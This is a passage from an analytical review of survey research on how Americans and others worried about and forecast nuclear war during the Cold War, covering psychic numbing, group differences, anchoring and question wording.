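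National polls suggest that any effect the film had on worry was small. The polling firm Yankelovich, Skelly and White asked Americans how much they worried about nuclear war. In June 1983, 51 percent said "a lot". In late September, three weeks after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner, 59 percent did. On 8 December, after the film, the warnings about nuclear winter and the end of the Geneva talks, the figure was 60 percent. Powell suggests that worry had reached a saturation point, but that seems doubtful because 40 percent of respondents could still have moved up to "a lot". Worry may instead have been subsiding by November until the film pushed it back up, or the film's effect may have mostly gone by December.

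Powell also found no visible change in 1983 in the share of people who thought nuclear war likely. The publicity did lead pollsters to ask about it more often, and four of that year's seven questions on the subject came in November or December.

At least one study reached a different conclusion about forecasts. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed the same people two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. They reported substantial effects on many measures, including estimates of the probability of nuclear war. The film might have raised those estimates by making war easier to imagine, or the public outcry might have lowered them by convincing people that leaders would be more careful. Many of the effects appeared in the whole sample, so the researchers thought the controversy around the film had contributed to them.

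This result weakens the claim that the film had no effect on forecasts, but it doesn't show that the film changed them. Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks three days after the broadcast, between the two rounds of interviews. If viewers and non-viewers both changed their estimates, that news could have been the reason. Fiske's conclusion also draws on many more studies of national, local and classroom samples, with interviews held from minutes to months after the broadcast.

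Coverage seems to have influenced forecasts mainly when it contained news that bore on the likelihood of war. The evidence counts against the simpler claim that vivid coverage raises stated probabilities. *The Day After* showed what a nuclear war would do to Kansas and Missouri, and it changed people's beliefs about the consequences of war. But they knew it was fiction, and they learned nothing new from it about what Soviet or American leaders were likely to do. The reports of November 1950 described actual fighting between Chinese and American forces, and forecasts jumped within days.

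Over a longer period, too, Americans grew more pessimistic about the consequences of nuclear war but no more likely to expect one. In March 1982, 53 percent told the Los Angeles Times poll that they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war. By November 1985 the figure was 63 percent, but the share who thought such a war likely had, if anything, fallen.

The film studies have several weaknesses. The controversy began well before the broadcast, so surveys taken a week or two earlier may have missed part of the effect. Non-viewers were a poor comparison group because they had heard about the film from the news and their friends. Viewers had chosen to watch, and many expected the film to upset them, which may have made them more likely to report that it had. Small student samples could have missed a change of a few percentage points. Comparing the weeks before and after one broadcast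 also could not detect dread that had built up over decades.

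## Were people numb to the threat or alert to it?

Fiske opened her 1986 review by comparing the average American, living with the possibility of nuclear war, to a friend who has cancer and a one in three chance of dying from it. The friend understands the diagnosis, but she seldom worries about it, thinks she can do nothing to change her odds and carries on with her normal life. Some people call her brave, and others say she is denying reality.

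The one-in-three figure combines people's estimates of the chance of war with their expectation of dying in it. In the Chicago sample, where the average estimate of the chance of war was one-half, a respondent who saw a two-thirds chance of dying in a war would reach that figure. In Pittsburgh, where the average was one-third, a respondent would have to be certain of dying in a war. When researchers asked what emotions came to mind, people typically named fear, terror and worry, but most seldom thought about nuclear war. Most also did not write to a newspaper or a member of Congress about nuclear weapons, join or fund an antinuclear group, or sign a petition.

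The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought people had stopped feeling a threat too terrible to take in. He called this *psychic numbing*. The rival explanation is that people were vigilant, responding to news of the danger but otherwise leaving alone what they thought they couldn't change.

People's calm is puzzling partly because their estimates were compared with a cancer prognosis. A prognosis often covers about five years, while the Pittsburgh answers covered a lifetime. One chance in three over forty years is only about 5 percent over five years, which is easier to live with. This difference is less able to explain any calm among the roughly two in five American adults who thought a world war within ten years more likely than not, but they may have been worried. Fiske compared the average estimate with the typical level of worry, and a minority who both expected war and worried about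 it could raise the average estimate without changing how the typical person felt. Only studies that measured expectation and worry in the same people can show whether those who expected war were worried about it.

### Lifton's case for numbing

Lifton developed the idea by studying survivors of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"*, most American researchers before him had wanted lessons for psychological warfare and for protecting Americans from a nuclear attack, whereas Lifton focused on the lasting damage to the victims. He found that survivors had closed themselves off from feeling. He thought this protected them at first, on the unspoken logic that if they felt nothing, death was not taking place. It also spared them a sense of complete helplessness.

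He then applied the idea to people who had never seen a nuclear explosion. In *Beyond psychic numbing* (1982), he considered the illusions behind preparations for nuclear war and saw hope in the growing public awareness that was strengthening the antinuclear movement. On this view, an American who tells a pollster that she seldom worries is keeping the fear out of her mind rather than indifferent to the threat, and the effort leaves her less able to act.

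The way people pictured nuclear war gives some support to the idea that they were numb to the threat. When Fiske and her collaborators asked people by telephone to describe a nuclear war, the typical answer contained about twice as much abstract as concrete content, and more about material ruin than about the dead and injured. Hiroshima survivors speak almost entirely of human misery. Lifton thought that people with vivid images of the end of the world were sensitive to something others had become numb to. One of his examples was Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor who moved the Doomsday Clock, who had a vision of skyscrapers crashing under a flaming sky. However, people usually describe an event more vaguely if they haven't lived through it, so abstract answers aren't necessarily a sign of numbness.

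Some clinicians met patients with severe nuclear fear. Proctor (2024), in *Splitting atomic minds*, a study of the psychoanalyst Hanna Segal and nuclear fear in 1980s Britain, cites a letter from a woman who worked in a psychiatric hospital. One of her patients had nightmares about nuclear disaster every night, and the letter writer regarded nuclear fear as a cause of mental distress as well as a symptom. The letter can't show that calm people had the same fear underneath, because this patient was plainly not numb.

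The Toronto student survey offers better evidence. Beardslee reports that the students who said they were not fearful or anxious at all expressed the most helplessness and showed the least interest in planning their future. Numb teenagers might well answer this way, but so might teenagers who had lost interest in most things, including nuclear war.

*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* summarizes three studies at the University of Connecticut. In a statistical model of the data from one of them, denial and a sense of power over political events each had a direct effect on whether people intended to act. If the model is right, denial explains some of the inaction that feeling powerless does not.

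### What would count against numbing?

If low worry is a sign of numbness and high worry is a sign that the numbness has ended, then no survey answer could count against the theory. To be testable, it has to predict something else about people who say they aren't worried. If the theory is right, they should avoid news and conversation about nuclear war, and this should harm them in some way, such as through helplessness or distress that shows up in indirect measures. A vivid reminder should either bring out their hidden fear or make them avoid the subject more. The theory would be hard to defend if calm people talked about the subject freely, coped well with their lives and became worried for a while whenever the danger grew.

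Psychologists have tried to measure numbing separately from worry. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), a review of research published since 1987, describes several attempts. Gwartney-Gibbs and Lach asked people whether they tried to learn about nuclear war, and whether they discussed their feelings about it or blocked them. Chandler measured denial by how optimistic people were about humanity's capacity to deal with the weapons. But someone who had considered the matter and trusted the leaders involved might also be optimistic, and would be scored as denying the danger. Other researchers reminded people of nuclear war and then gave them a general anxiety questionnaire, but the reminder itself may have caused the anxiety they measured.

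Only eight of the 256 articles in the review measured feelings with a validated scale. Interest in the subject has revived since 2020, but mostly among political scientists, who focus more on which nuclear policies people support, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*. The dispute over numbing therefore still depends largely on evidence from the 1980s.

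More recent writers also use "psychic numbing" in another sense. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, it means that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of deaths, so killing 100,000 foreign civilians can matter less to them than losing far fewer of their own troops. This may help explain why some Americans would support a nuclear strike, but it doesn't imply that anyone is suppressing fear for their own life.

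### Paying attention without taking action

Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, doubted that the gap between belief and action needed a special explanation. Most people pay little attention to politics and do nothing political beyond voting, if that. Fiske concluded that the discrepancies were "not at all surprising" given how citizens respond to other political issues.

People also saw no sign that acting would help. In deciding whether to act, the chance of war matters less than how much the action would change it. If a person thinks the chance of war is one in three, and would still be one in three after she wrote to Congress, the hope of preventing war gives her no reason to write. Fiske argued that such a person is not irrational to stay unworried and inactive, provided she is right about her influence. Informed people disagreed about whether citizens' protests affected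 nuclear policy at all, so nobody knew whether she was right.

Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, likewise traced inaction to a sense that individual action does not matter. They added that people who feel this way may also lose the ability to tell real threats from false ones. This complicates the vigilance account, because powerlessness could then make people less alert as well as less active, even without repressed fear.

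Even so, many people did react to events, as they had to China's entry into the Korean War and the destruction of the Korean airliner. After the broadcast of *The Day After*, people called a toll-free number shown on television and contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, mainly to ask for information. They were also far less likely to say that they put the threat out of their minds. This partly supports Lifton, since it implies that many people had been putting it out of their minds. But if a television film and its publicity could interrupt the habit, and people's extra thoughts about nuclear war faded within weeks, ordinary inattention explains the habit about as well as a deep defence against terror does.

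Attempts to frighten people into action had mixed results. In one of the Connecticut studies, arousing fear made women more active on nuclear arms control and men less so. Numbing could explain why the men became less active, but it doesn't explain why the women became more active.

### Five attitudes to the same threat

S. B. Hamilton and colleagues at Colorado State University suspected that people coped with the threat in different ways. They identified a range of attitudes, each combining a belief about nuclear war with an emotional response. In one version of their questionnaire, they asked for the probability of a full-scale nuclear war within ten years, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant certainty. Fiske describes five of the attitudes.

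| Type | Belief about nuclear war | Reported feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Romanticists | Human goodness will prevent it | Little thought, worry or anxiety |
| Hedonists | Highly probable, which justifies immediate gratification | Strong personal impact, but only moderate worry and anxiety |
| Altruistic fatalists | Quite possible and not preventable, so people should work for the good of humanity in the meantime | Low personal impact and anxiety |
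| Deterrentists | Moderately probable | Some worry and anxiety |
| Disarmists | Calls for disarmament | The most thought, worry and anxiety |

Hedonists thought war highly probable but worried less than disarmists did. Fatalists took the danger seriously but reported little anxiety. Worry therefore depended on more than the perceived chance of war, and it was highest among people who wanted to change policy. Romanticists' calm follows directly from their faith in human nature, though that faith could also have been a way of hiding fear. Fiske called these results preliminary, and at least some of them came from college students.

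### Activists and survivalists

Antinuclear activists and survivalists both seem to have thought about nuclear war far more than other people did, but they responded to the threat very differently. In a 1983 study by the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw, activists believed that people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one, while survivalists believed that nobody could prevent one but that they themselves could survive it.

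Activists believed strongly that their own political actions could make a difference. They thought that citizens working together could lower the chance of war and had a duty to try, although they blamed governments for creating the danger. They also had support from family and friends. Survivalists held historical forces responsible for nuclear war, rather than governments or citizens. Despite their preparations, they felt they had little control over their lives in general.

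Even activists thought about nuclear war for only minutes a day. In some studies, they reported more worry, anxiety and anger than other people, but less hopelessness. The typical American didn't expect to prevent a nuclear war or survive one, did nothing, and seldom thought about it.

People therefore tended to keep the threat in mind when they saw something they could do about it. The vigilance account predicts this, but Lifton's followers could claim to predict it too, because they would expect the people who shut the threat out to be those without hope. The two accounts differ over whether shutting it out harmed people.

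### Were the worried worse off?

Among Goldenring and Doctor's teenage students in California, those most worried about nuclear war scored significantly better on statements measuring self-esteem and adjustment. They had also talked about nuclear war more often with their parents and were more hopeful that it could be prevented. In Finland, young people who were confident that they could help prevent war were more anxious about it than those who saw no possibility of change. In Toronto, more fearful students thought more about their own future and felt more able to influence politics.

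These results count against the popular idea that fear of the bomb was crippling a generation. They do not settle the argument about numbing, since Lifton also thought it healthier to face the danger than to avoid it. They also do not show that worry is good for teenagers, because confident students with talkative parents may find it easier to learn about nuclear war and to admit that it worries them. In Chicago, the high school juniors who raised nuclear issues in interviews did not differ from their classmates in coping ability, drug abuse or delinquency.

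By contrast, the psychologist Michael Newcomb found that nuclear anxiety was associated with low self-esteem, drug use and a lack of social support. Fiske pointed out that vulnerable people might fixate on the nuclear threat, or that the threat might make people vulnerable.

Some of the conflict may come from the questionnaires. Newcomb asked people how frightened they were of nuclear weapons, but also how likely war was and whether they would survive it. Diamond and Bachman measured worry and expectation separately and found a different pattern. According to Powell, the students who expected annihilation were more likely to feel worthless, alienated from their communities and dissatisfied with life. They also distrusted political institutions, whereas the frequent worriers were politically engaged. A single score that mixed fear with pessimism could therefore make worried people look troubled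 when the pessimists were the unhappy ones.

### Could surveys have missed a deeper fear?

Fiske's warning that worried researchers tend to overestimate other people's distress applied to much of this field. *'Wars Begin in the Minds of Men'* (Michaels, 2022) describes how practitioners of "nuclear psychiatry" studied the psychological effects of the nuclear threat and publicized their findings as a contribution to the antinuclear movement, which gave them a reason to look for distress and report it. Psychologists had made this mistake before. After Hiroshima they expected widespread fear of the bomb and worked to calm it, but they gradually did less when ordinary people turned out to be less concerned than expected. Fiske's warning is harder to dismiss as partisan because she ended her review with advice on how to keep nuclear war in the public mind.

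Fiske's critics could reply that a telephone interview is a poor way to find fear that people hide from strangers or from themselves. She partly accepted this. She thought that whatever makes people reluctant to report worry in public may also make them reluctant to admit it in private, and that this would be hard to test. Clinical interviews went deeper and found intense fear in some people. But those interviewed were not typical, and some may have chosen a therapist known to be a peace activist. Fiske concluded that no one knew whether the interviews had revealed something about those individuals or about everyone. Finding out would have required in-depth interviews with a representative sample, which apparently nobody had done.

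Beardslee took young people's fears very seriously, but he acknowledged that no study had shown serious psychological harm from the nuclear threat, and that no large study had looked for it. He also thought many researchers had avoided the subject because they found it so painful, which could bias the field in the other direction.

In Toronto, 16 percent of students said they had sought counselling or advice at school about their worries over nuclear war, and 9 percent said they had done so elsewhere. "Advice" could mean a short talk with a teacher, but these students were neither numb nor hiding their fear. Numbing may well describe some people, but applying it to the average American means assuming that low reported worry conceals a fear that no representative study has found.

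### How closely did worry follow likelihood?

Worry and the expectation of war sometimes rose together, but a person's level of worry did not reliably indicate whether they expected war. Both had risen among American high school seniors by 1982, yet Diamond and Bachman found almost no correlation between the two in individual students. The link was also inconsistent among adults. Survivalists expected war without worrying, Hamilton's fatalists took it seriously without much anxiety, and activists worried more than other people but gave higher estimates of the chance of war in only some of the studies.

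The near-zero correlation calls for some caution, because answers to one or two survey questions contain a good deal of random error, which pulls any correlation toward zero. The seniors also judged the chance of "annihilation" rather than war, and no comparable study of adults seems to exist. Still, a strong link should have shown up despite these flaws.

This is evidence against the idea that people simply turned their fear into a number, because the most worried should then have given the highest estimates. But how often people worry is different from how much dread they feel when an interviewer raises the subject, and nearly everyone reported fear when asked. That dread could have raised everyone's estimate, even though it wouldn't explain why one person said 10 percent and another 60.

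The seniors who expected annihilation were generally unhappy, which might also have raised their forecasts, much as sad news raised estimates of other risks in Johnson and Tversky's experiment. If so, low mood affected their forecasts more than fear of the bomb did. But expecting annihilation could also have made them unhappy.

Numbness is hard to reconcile with the view that fear inflated the estimates. Dread would have little effect on the judgment of people who had stopped feeling it, so numbness should have lowered their estimates. If people who seldom worried still put the chance of nuclear war at one in three, they probably based that figure mostly on something other than fear, such as their view of the superpowers or how the interviewer worded the question.

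## Which groups expected nuclear war most?

The largest gaps in Americans' forecasts were between people with more and less schooling and between black and white teenagers. Women often reported more worry than men, but findings are mixed on whether they also thought nuclear war more likely. Men were more willing to use force. Fiske concluded that Americans' responses to nuclear war differed "surprisingly little" by age, gender, race, education, income and political ideology. Her summary covers both beliefs and feelings, and is more accurate for some than for others.

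### Women and men

Boys and girls in the national survey of high school seniors gave nearly the same forecasts. In 1976 the share expecting annihilation in their lifetimes was about three percentage points higher among boys, and by 1982 it was less than a point higher among girls.

Women said they were worried more often than men did. *Interpersonal consequences of expressing concern about nuclear war* (Dew, 1985) cites 1983 Newsweek figures showing that 58 percent of women and 50 percent of men were concerned about the issue. *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students* (Rabow, Hernandez and Newcombe, 1990) reports that among 288 American, British and Swedish students who took Michael Newcomb's Nuclear Attitudes Questionnaire, women scored higher than men on concern and on fear for the future. In Finland, girls also seemed to react more strongly than boys to the threat of war. But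 girls were no more likely than boys to raise nuclear issues in interviews in Chicago, or to feel afraid every day in Toronto.

Fiske suspected that some of the gap between men and women came from what people were willing to say. If others think less of a man who admits to fear, men will report less fear than they feel. Dew tested whether people do think less of such men. Each of 120 students at the University of Richmond read a questionnaire that another student had supposedly filled in, then rated how much they would like to meet that person and how likely they were to become friends. Dew had written the answers herself, varying only the person's sex and one reply about the news, which expressed concern about nuclear weapons, the Soviet build-up or nothing in particular. The students were no less willing to befriend a man who worried about nuclear weapons than a woman who did.

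This weakens Fiske's explanation only a little. Ten men and ten women read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest penalty. A single line in a long questionnaire is also easy to overlook. And men may keep quiet about fear out of habit, whatever their friends would think.

If girls really felt more dread than boys and still gave the same forecasts, dread can't have inflated the forecasts much. But if girls only reported more dread, both sexes may have been equally afraid, and their equal forecasts wouldn't show whether fear had inflated them. For worry among the seniors, Beardslee gives figures for boys but says only that girls showed a similarly dramatic change, so the evidence that women worried more comes from other samples.

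Some researchers did find that women thought nuclear war more likely than men did. Thompson (1992), in *The Prospect of Nuclear War*, surveyed Canadian soldiers, reservists and psychology students in May and June 1991, soon after the Gulf War, and found this difference for the near, the foreseeable and the distant future. Thompson also cites a 1989 study in which women gave significantly higher odds than men, and a 1986 study in which men were nearly twice as likely as women to deny that nuclear war was possible. Women may have given higher estimates because they were more afraid, but they may also have had less confidence in deterrence.

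Newcomb's questionnaire doesn't resolve this. Women scored lower than men on its denial scale, but according to Thompson, Newcomb suggested that people who think nuclear war improbable are showing denial. If the scale reflects that view, thinking war likely would lower a woman's denial score even if she coped with the threat no differently from a man.

The gender gap in support for force is better established. Smith (1984), in *The Polls*, compared men's and women's answers in 285 poll results on violence, from war to spanking. Men favored the forceful option more than women did in over 87 percent of them, by an average of just over nine percentage points. On questions about using the military abroad, the average gap was about ten points.

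The gap between men and women is less uniform on the nuclear questions in Smith's collection. In August 1945, 86 percent of men and 83 percent of women approved of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities. In 1961, 87 percent of men and 75 percent of women said they would choose an all-out nuclear war over living under Communist rule. Only 4 percent of men and 7 percent of women chose Communist rule, and most of the gap arose because twice as many women as men were undecided. In 1981, 63 percent of men and 55 percent of women said they would vote for nuclear disarmament. Almost equal shares of men and women would have voted against it, and again more women had no opinion.

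### Young and old

College students reported more distress about nuclear war than their parents did. Fiske had the same doubt about this finding as about the one for women, since adults may worry as much as students but admit it less. Younger generations were also somewhat less willing to accept the use of nuclear weapons. She thought this might be because major political events shape people's attitudes most when they happen around adolescence.

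Parents and children seldom talked about nuclear war. Of the Californian teenagers Goldenring and Doctor surveyed, 51 percent had never discussed it with their parents and another 39 percent had done so only a few times. In one study, students' views on nuclear war resembled what they believed their parents thought, but not what their parents actually thought. Only 17 percent of the Swedish teenagers thought that adults were very worried. So most teenagers were probably not just repeating what they had heard at home.

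The different time horizons in the questions make it harder to say whether the young also thought war more likely. Differences between age groups may also have causes other than age. In an earlier survey from January and February 1990, Thompson found that three of 33 Canadian soldiers mentioned nuclear war as a concern without prompting, compared with 12 of 65 students. The soldiers also thought nuclear war in the near future less likely. They were older than the students but had also trained to survive a nuclear attack. Partly for this reason, Thompson added reservists, many of whom were also students, to the 1991 survey.

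### Schooling, class and race

Mueller used 184 poll readings from the early Cold War, broken down by education, to estimate what share of each group expected a world war when the country was not fighting in Korea. He estimated that 42 percent of people with a grade school education expected one within five years, compared with 34 percent of those with a high school education and 26 percent of the college-educated. For a war within six months, the shares were 15, 7 and 1 percent. But for periods of ten years or more, the differences shrank greatly and even began to reverse.

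The college-educated were therefore about as likely as everyone else to expect a world war eventually, but less likely to expect one soon. This pattern can't easily be explained by people with less schooling being readier to say yes to an interviewer, because that should have raised their answers for long periods as well as short ones. Education also didn't keep people calm in a crisis, since the Korean War raised expectations by about 19 points among the college-educated and 13 points among those with only a grade school education.

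These results also show how easily a single question can mislead. One researcher looked only at a two-year question and concluded that educated people were optimists, while a NORC report on 25- and 50-year questions found no difference by education. In the mid-1950s, NORC asked people who expected no war within two years whether war with Russia could be avoided entirely. Well-educated people readily agreed that it could, so on this question they appeared to be long-term optimists.

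Among high school seniors in 1982, 46 percent of black students and 34 percent of white students expected nuclear or biological annihilation in their lifetimes. Students who did not plan to go to college were also consistently more pessimistic than those who did. Beardslee took these results as evidence that the nuclear threat did not concern only teenagers from better-off families.

Beardslee also reports that the survey showed few class differences in how much students worried about a variety of problems. Students with and without college plans therefore seem to have differed more in what they expected than in how much they worried. The reverse is usually claimed for women and men. A bleaker view of the future in general could explain the difference in expectations. Among the seniors, expecting annihilation went with alienation and low self-esteem, and students who faced discrimination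 or poor job prospects had reason to be pessimistic about more than nuclear war. This explanation is a guess. Beardslee's figures also don't show how much of the racial gap would remain among students with the same college plans.

Other surveys of teenagers found smaller differences or none. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, a survey of 10,720 high school students in New Jersey, reports similar answers across economic backgrounds and types of school. Half of the students expected a major nuclear blast, and a quarter expected a nuclear war involving the United States. In Chicago, students who brought up nuclear issues did not differ from the others by race or class. In Toronto, however, students who felt afraid every day tended to be younger and to come from poorer families.

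In some studies, adults with more education or income were less willing to use nuclear force, but other studies found no difference. Support for a mutual nuclear freeze was about the same regardless of sex, age, education or income.

### Hawks, doves and activists

In the early Cold War, people who expected war tended to be hawks. Mueller compared war expectations with answers to other questions in hundreds of tables. People who were optimistic about avoiding war tended to favour arms limits and compromise in peace talks, and to oppose threats to use nuclear weapons. Pessimists were more willing to use force. They also leaned towards isolationism and were less enthusiastic about foreign aid and the United Nations. Mueller describes the direction of these links but not their strength.

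On some questions, people had to choose between their politics and their general outlook. Doves tended to say that the American policy of toughness towards Russia would help to keep the peace, even though they disliked the policy and so had a motive to say it would lead to war. They also opposed using the hydrogen bomb but thought its existence made war less likely. Mueller found that optimism outweighed political preference in every such case. This is good evidence against expressive reporting, because people who wanted to promote a cause would have given the opposite answers.

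The division between hawks and doves explained only part of the pattern. Mueller used surveys from 1948 to 1957 to separate people who expected war within two years, people who expected it later, and people who thought it avoidable or at least ten years away. The middle group was the most likely to support existing policy, including the Korean War, troops abroad and higher taxes for defence. Mueller thought the optimists supported it less because they disliked military assertiveness, and the pessimists because they wanted the country to stay out of foreign entanglements.

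By the 1980s the best-known pessimists were peace activists. Darland surveyed people who protested for nuclear disarmament and people who did not. The protesters rated nuclear war as more likely and more severe, and expressed more concern. Fiske cites two other studies in which activists gave higher estimates than the public, but her own research with colleagues did not find this. She saw reasons for either result. Activists often imagine nuclear war, which might make it seem more likely, but they also believe political action can reduce the danger.

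These studies don't show that doves in general had become more pessimistic than hawks. Activists were a tiny minority even of the Americans who wanted a nuclear freeze, and beliefs in general varied little with ideology. Survivalists, who favoured a strong defence, also expected war in one study, though another study's findings conflicted with this. Among high school seniors, those who worried most about nuclear war tended to oppose unilateral disarmament.

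People may have feared different things in the two periods. Someone who expected war in 1950 probably had a Soviet attack in mind, and more military force was a natural response. The activists of the 1980s often feared the arms race itself, so they saw more weapons as part of the danger. If so, a reader can't infer a person's politics from a high forecast without knowing what kind of war that person expected.

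### How large were the gaps?

A gap of a few percentage points means more near 0 or 100 percent than near 50. Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, allows for this:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Researchers conventionally call an h of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table gives h as a positive number for the main comparisons, whichever group is higher.

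| Measure | Groups compared | Answers | h | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood: annihilation in lifetime, 1982 | Girls and boys | 36.0% and 35.3% | 0.01 | Beardslee |
| Likelihood: annihilation in lifetime, 1982 | Black and white seniors | 46% and 34% | 0.25 | Beardslee |
| Likelihood: world war within 5 years, early Cold War | Grade school and college | 42% and 26% | 0.34 | Mueller |
| Likelihood: world war within 6 months, early Cold War | Grade school and college | 15% and 1% | 0.60 | Mueller |
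| Worry: concerned about nuclear war, 1983 | Women and men | 58% and 50% | 0.16 | Dew |
| Force: nuclear war rather than Communist rule, 1961 | Women and men | 75% and 87% | 0.31 | Smith |
| Force: approve of Reagan's nuclear weapons policies, 1983 | Women and men | 31% and 52% | 0.43 | Dew |

Fiske's summary holds up well for gender, where the difference in worry was small and high school seniors' forecasts were almost identical. It is also consistent with the larger gap over the use of force, which she describes separately. The clearest exceptions are the forecasts by race and schooling, though they don't directly contradict her. She was mainly describing adults, while the racial gap comes from the seniors and the education gap from polls taken decades earlier. Still, the 12-point gap between black and white seniors was about as large as the rise in boys' expectation of annihilation between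 1976 and 1982.

The widest of these gaps in forecasts was smaller than the effect of asking about ten years instead of two. In Mueller's data, that effect is an h of 0.77.

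## Did people treat their answers as probabilities?

People treated their answers as probabilities only loosely. People with a definite probability in mind should give about the same figure however they are asked, give a higher one for a longer period, and take it into account in their plans. In the 1980s, an arbitrary number in a questionnaire was enough to change people's estimates of the chance of nuclear war. But estimates did rise with the length of the period, and there is some evidence that Americans who thought war likely saved less money.

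### An arbitrary number in the question

In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked people to estimate the exact percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. This effect is called anchoring, because a number mentioned beforehand pulls later estimates toward it. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and adjust too little.

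Perhaps the wheel swayed people because few of them had given much thought to the membership of the United Nations. In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous tested the same effect on a subject that most people had already thought and cared about. Between January 1985 and May 1987, he gave more than 2,000 people questionnaires about nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Before giving their own estimates, some had to say whether the chance of war was greater or less than 1 percent. Others had to compare it with 90 percent, or with 99 percent in one version. A control group gave estimates without seeing a number first.

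People who had seen the 1 percent figure gave lower estimates than the control group, and people who had seen 90 or 99 percent gave higher ones. It made no significant difference whether Plous asked for the chance that war would happen or the chance that it would not. The effect also did not seem to depend on how familiar people were with nuclear issues or how concerned they were about war.

Plous's account gives no averages for these surveys, so it shows the direction of the shift but not its size. In another experiment he describes, real estate agents toured a house in Tucson and valued it. Agents whose information packet listed the house at $149,900 valued it about $14,500 higher than agents who saw a listing price of $119,900. About half of the difference in listing price carried over into their valuations, compared with a little over a third in the wheel experiment. Nuclear estimates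 may not have shifted by a similar proportion, but these examples suggest that anchoring can have a substantial effect.

Anchoring may occur partly because respondents reasonably take the number in the question as a hint. If a researcher asks whether the chance of war is above 90 percent, perhaps some experts think it is. But anchoring also occurs with numbers that nobody could take seriously. George Quattrone and his colleagues asked whether the average college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53, and found that absurdly high anchors influenced estimates just as much as plausible ones.

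Expertise, payment and warnings do little to prevent anchoring. The listing price influenced the agents in Tucson even though most had sold houses for several years, and only one in ten named it among their main considerations. Other researchers offered money for accurate answers and still found anchoring. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, researchers explained the effect to participants and asked them to resist it, but it still appeared in 14 of 18 questions. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter that cites Plous's surveys, describes the effect as extremely robust.

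Anchoring suggests that people have a vague idea and work out a number when someone asks for one, using whatever is at hand. The agents surely had some idea of what a house in Tucson was worth, and their valuations stayed within a believable range. People could likewise have had an opinion about nuclear war, but a person who said 30 percent in 1985 might have said 20 or 45 on a differently printed form.

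The people most concerned about nuclear war apparently shifted their estimates as easily as everyone else, so even they had not settled on a number. If dread had fixed a high figure in their minds, their estimates should have been the hardest to shift.

Most pollsters did not first ask people to compare the chance of war with an arbitrary figure, but any percentage scale, such as the one on Eurobarometer's card, shows respondents some numbers. Someone who is unsure may see a middle position on such a card as a natural answer. The card may have influenced every year's figure, but it stayed the same from year to year, so it can't explain why Western Europeans' average answer fell during the 1980s.

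### The word "war" and the choice of answers

Yes-or-no answers were similarly imprecise and changed with the wording of the question. In 1976, more Americans expected a "war" than a "world war", and in the 1940s, fewer expected war when they were also offered the answer "a fairly good chance to avoid it". Mueller found a comparable case in a Gallup question from late 1959, which listed possible developments and asked which would have happened in 20 years' time. Fewer people picked "atomic war between Russia and America" from the list than expected a world war within just five years when pollsters asked in the usual way.

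Most Americans assumed that a world war would be nuclear, so the fact that one event is narrower than the other does not fully explain this. People looking down a list can pass over an atomic war without denying that it will happen, while people asked directly about war have to answer yes or no, or admit to having no opinion.

Poll answers about war in general can easily be mistaken for answers about nuclear war. *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982) cites a late 1981 Associated Press/NBC News survey, in which 76 percent of Americans believed war was likely within a few years, as evidence that the public took the threat of nuclear war seriously. A few months later, Gallup's figure for nuclear war was 48 percent, even though the period was longer, at ten years. Many people in the earlier poll were probably thinking of a smaller war.

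Pollsters often asked questions in pairs. They asked first about the next ten years, then asked people who said yes about the next five and people who said no about the next 25. Mueller found that people answered these paired questions much as they answered single ones. Answers differed more when questions named different events or offered different alternatives.

Translation adds another difficulty. In 1986 Gallup's affiliates asked people in more than thirty countries to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from 0 to 10. Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, lists the share who put the chance at 50 percent or more. That share was 49 percent in the United States, 45 in Ecuador, 43 in Chile and 38 in Australia, but only 18 in West Germany, 19 in South Korea and 15 in Turkey. In South Africa it was 49 percent among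 black respondents and 33 percent among white respondents.

Ecuadorians rated a world war more than twice as likely as West Germans did, though both were judging the same event. They may have had different information or different politics, but the countries nearest the likely battlefields gave some of the lowest answers, while several in South America gave some of the highest. Slemrod warned that "world war" might not mean the same thing in every language, and people in different countries may also have used the scale differently. These differences are a good reason not to read much into a gap of a few points between two countries' polls.

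### Did people allow for the number of years?

More Americans expected a world war when the question covered a longer period, as they should if they were thinking in probabilities. The table gives the average share who expected one in Mueller's polls from 1947 to 1963. For comparison, the last column shows the chance of war over each period at a constant annual risk of 9.1 percent, which matches the polls at ten years.

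| Period in the question | Share who expected a world war | Chance of war at a constant 9.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15% | 5% |
| 1 year | 22% | 9% |
| 2 years | 25% | 17% |
| 5 years | 39% | 38% |
| 10 years | 62% | 62% |
| 25 years | 72% | 91% |
| Lifetime | 63% | Depends on age |

The two columns agree closely at five years. For shorter periods, more people expected war than a constant risk would suggest, and for 25 years, fewer did. The share expecting war rose with the length of the period, but too little, as if people had noticed the number of years without giving it full weight.

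This comparison is only a rough guide, because a share of respondents is not a probability. People might say yes whenever they think war is more likely than not. Someone who sees a steady risk of 3 percent a year should then say no when asked about the next ten years, because the chance of war is 26 percent, and yes when asked about the next 25, because it is 53 percent. The small rise between ten and 25 years suggests that few people saw the risk this way. Most of those who expected a world war expected it within ten years.

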